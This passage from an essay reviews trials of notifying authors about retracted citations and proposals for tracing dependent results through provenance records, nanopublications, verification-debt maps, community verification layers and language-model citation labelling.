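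A team at the University of Oxford built RetractoBot, a program that finds papers citing a retracted article and e-mails their authors. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a randomised trial of the program covering 15,921 retracted articles. In early 2024 RetractoBot sent 246,749 e-mails for half of these articles and none for the other half. The researchers counted new citations to both groups from May 2024 to May 2025.

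The e-mails had no significant effect on citation rate (difference −0.007, interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question had not known about any of the retractions. Only about one e-mail in sixteen got a survey answer, so other recipients may have been better informed.

This is good evidence that e-mailing earlier citers doesn't reduce new citations much within a year. It is weaker evidence about invalidation. Many of the new citations probably came from people who had never cited the article and so received no e-mail. DeVito and colleagues suggest that alerts in reference software may already have had some effect, which would leave less room for the e-mails to reduce citations. The trial also did not measure whether recipients corrected their old papers.

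Avenell and colleagues ran a trial to test whether alerting authors to retracted evidence leads to corrections. They identified 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that cited 27 retracted trials as evidence, and judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45, in most cases substantially. They then e-mailed authors about 86 of the publications, up to three times if nobody replied, and sometimes copied in the journal editor. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not lead to more corrections. After a year, only nine publications had been corrected, and those whose findings were likely to change were no more likely to be corrected than the others.

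Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark every publication that cites retracted work until its authors have resolved the concern. At present, a review stays in good standing unless its authors correct it. The proposal would also put warnings on many papers that cite a retracted trial only as background, unless journals marked only reviews that had used the trial's data.

### Recording what a result was made from

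Results that depend on a retracted one would be much easier to trace and withdraw if researchers recorded dependencies as they worked. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium approved in 2013, is a common vocabulary for provenance records. A PROV record might state which dataset an analysis used, which graph it produced, and who ran it. If the dataset turns out to be faulty, a program can list everything that came from it. But PROV describes how a result was produced, not what would justify it. If a graph came from two datasets, the record does not show whether either one alone would have been enough.

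Nanopublications are closer to the records that a truth maintenance system needs. Each one contains a single claim, such as that a certain gene affects a certain disease, and records where the claim came from and who published it. A later paper can cite that claim instead of a whole article. A related format, the micropublication, also represents the evidence and arguments for a claim. Researchers could in principle build a dependency graph from such records, but someone has to write them, and most papers are still plain text.

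For decades, software developers have used tools that track dependencies and update whatever a change affects. A build system such as Make, which Stuart Feldman wrote at Bell Labs in 1976, uses a list of the files each part of a program is made from. When a file changes, Make rebuilds only the parts that depend on it. Some newer systems also check whether a rebuilt part is identical to the old one, and if it is, they don't rebuild the parts that depend on it.

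A meta-analysis could work the same way. In the hormone example, suspending E is a crude response, because E averages three trials and only one used the faulty test. It would be better to recalculate the average from the other two and alert guideline writers only if the answer has changed. Stopping early when the answer is unchanged would save a lot of work, because in at least seven in ten of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated without retracted trials, the pooled effect kept its direction and statistical significance. If updating a result requires a new experiment, a computer can only report that the result needs redoing. The nearest thing to a complete system in research is Lean, which lists the gaps behind any theorem, however many steps back they are.

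### Proposals for research done with AI

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose such records for researchers who work with AI. They use "verification debt" for the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea that is openly provisional creates no debt until someone uses it to design an experiment or support another claim. Each further step then makes an error more damaging and its origin harder to reconstruct.

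Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest keeping a map of the project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map shows whether a person or an AI system introduced each item and who has checked it. At decision gates, work stops until someone has checked the claims that the next stage needs or a named person has accepted the risk. If a test contradicts a claim, everything that depends on the claim goes back to review. They also warn about rings of claims that support one another.

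The map has no rule for when other support is enough to keep a claim, so a person would have to decide each case. This is slower than Doyle's method but probably wiser, since two lines of support in a real project are seldom fully independent. AI agents could draft the map, though people would have to correct it. Nobody has tested whether the map works. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong and that a recorded check may have been superficial.

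Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose collecting checks from the whole research community. They argue that scientists already test much work when they reuse code, teach a proof or compare methods, but leave the results in private notes. Under their scheme, each check becomes a public record attached to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper. The records have eight levels, from a note that a paper is relevant, through running its code and replicating its finding, to successful use in later work. Contributors give their judgement before seeing anyone else's. Such a system might have exposed the unpublished doubts about Aβ∗56 much earlier.

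The top level deserves some caution, given that Voevodsky's faulty lemma also had years of successful use behind it.

Zong and Zhang also propose a score for deciding what to check next:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain) / cost

Fit is how well a checker's skills suit the task, and gain is how much a check of a given depth would add. Suppose a retraction casts doubt on a guideline that would take ten hours to check and a laboratory study that would take one. If the guideline matters 20 times as much and the other terms are equal, its score is twice as high (20/10 against 1/1), so it is checked first. The formula suits this kind of sorting after a retraction but is less good at finding errors nobody suspects. Because it multiplies the terms, a result that everyone trusts has an uncertainty near zero and gets a low priority however much depends on it. Ego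 depletion would have been such a result for years.

### Why citations are not enough to trace dependence

For papers already in print, tracing has to start from citations, which rarely show whether a paper's conclusion depends on the cited result. The retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied had 82,398 citations, so finding the 847 reviews that pooled the trials' data would have meant checking nearly a hundred citations per review. The share of dependent citations may be much higher elsewhere. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examined 24 late citations of a retracted paper and found that 15 relied on its results. However, the study presents these as individual cases, and a paper can rely on a result without needing it for its conclusion.

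Authors know which citations their results depend on and could mark them when they submit a paper. This would take minutes, but they gain nothing from it, and each marked dependency could later lead to a warning on their own work. The nine corrections in the trial by Avenell and colleagues suggest that most authors will do little even when told exactly what is wrong. OpenAI controlled both of its dependent manuscripts, but an ordinary retraction involves dozens of authors and journals, none of whom is responsible for coordinating with the others.

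Language models could label old citations instead, but they would make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a retracted paper, 20 of them depend on its results, and a model labels 95% of each kind correctly. It would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 papers that cite the retracted one only as background, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. Suspending all 68 flagged papers automatically would be unfair to most of their authors, but having a person check them would take much less work than checking all 1,000.

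Missed links are harder to deal with because the results beyond them can be missed too. If a model finds each dependent link 95% of the time, it will find a result five steps away, reached by a single chain, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Systematic reviews avoid most of this difficulty because they list the trials they pooled. A program could match those lists against the Retraction Watch data every working day, without guessing which citations matter.
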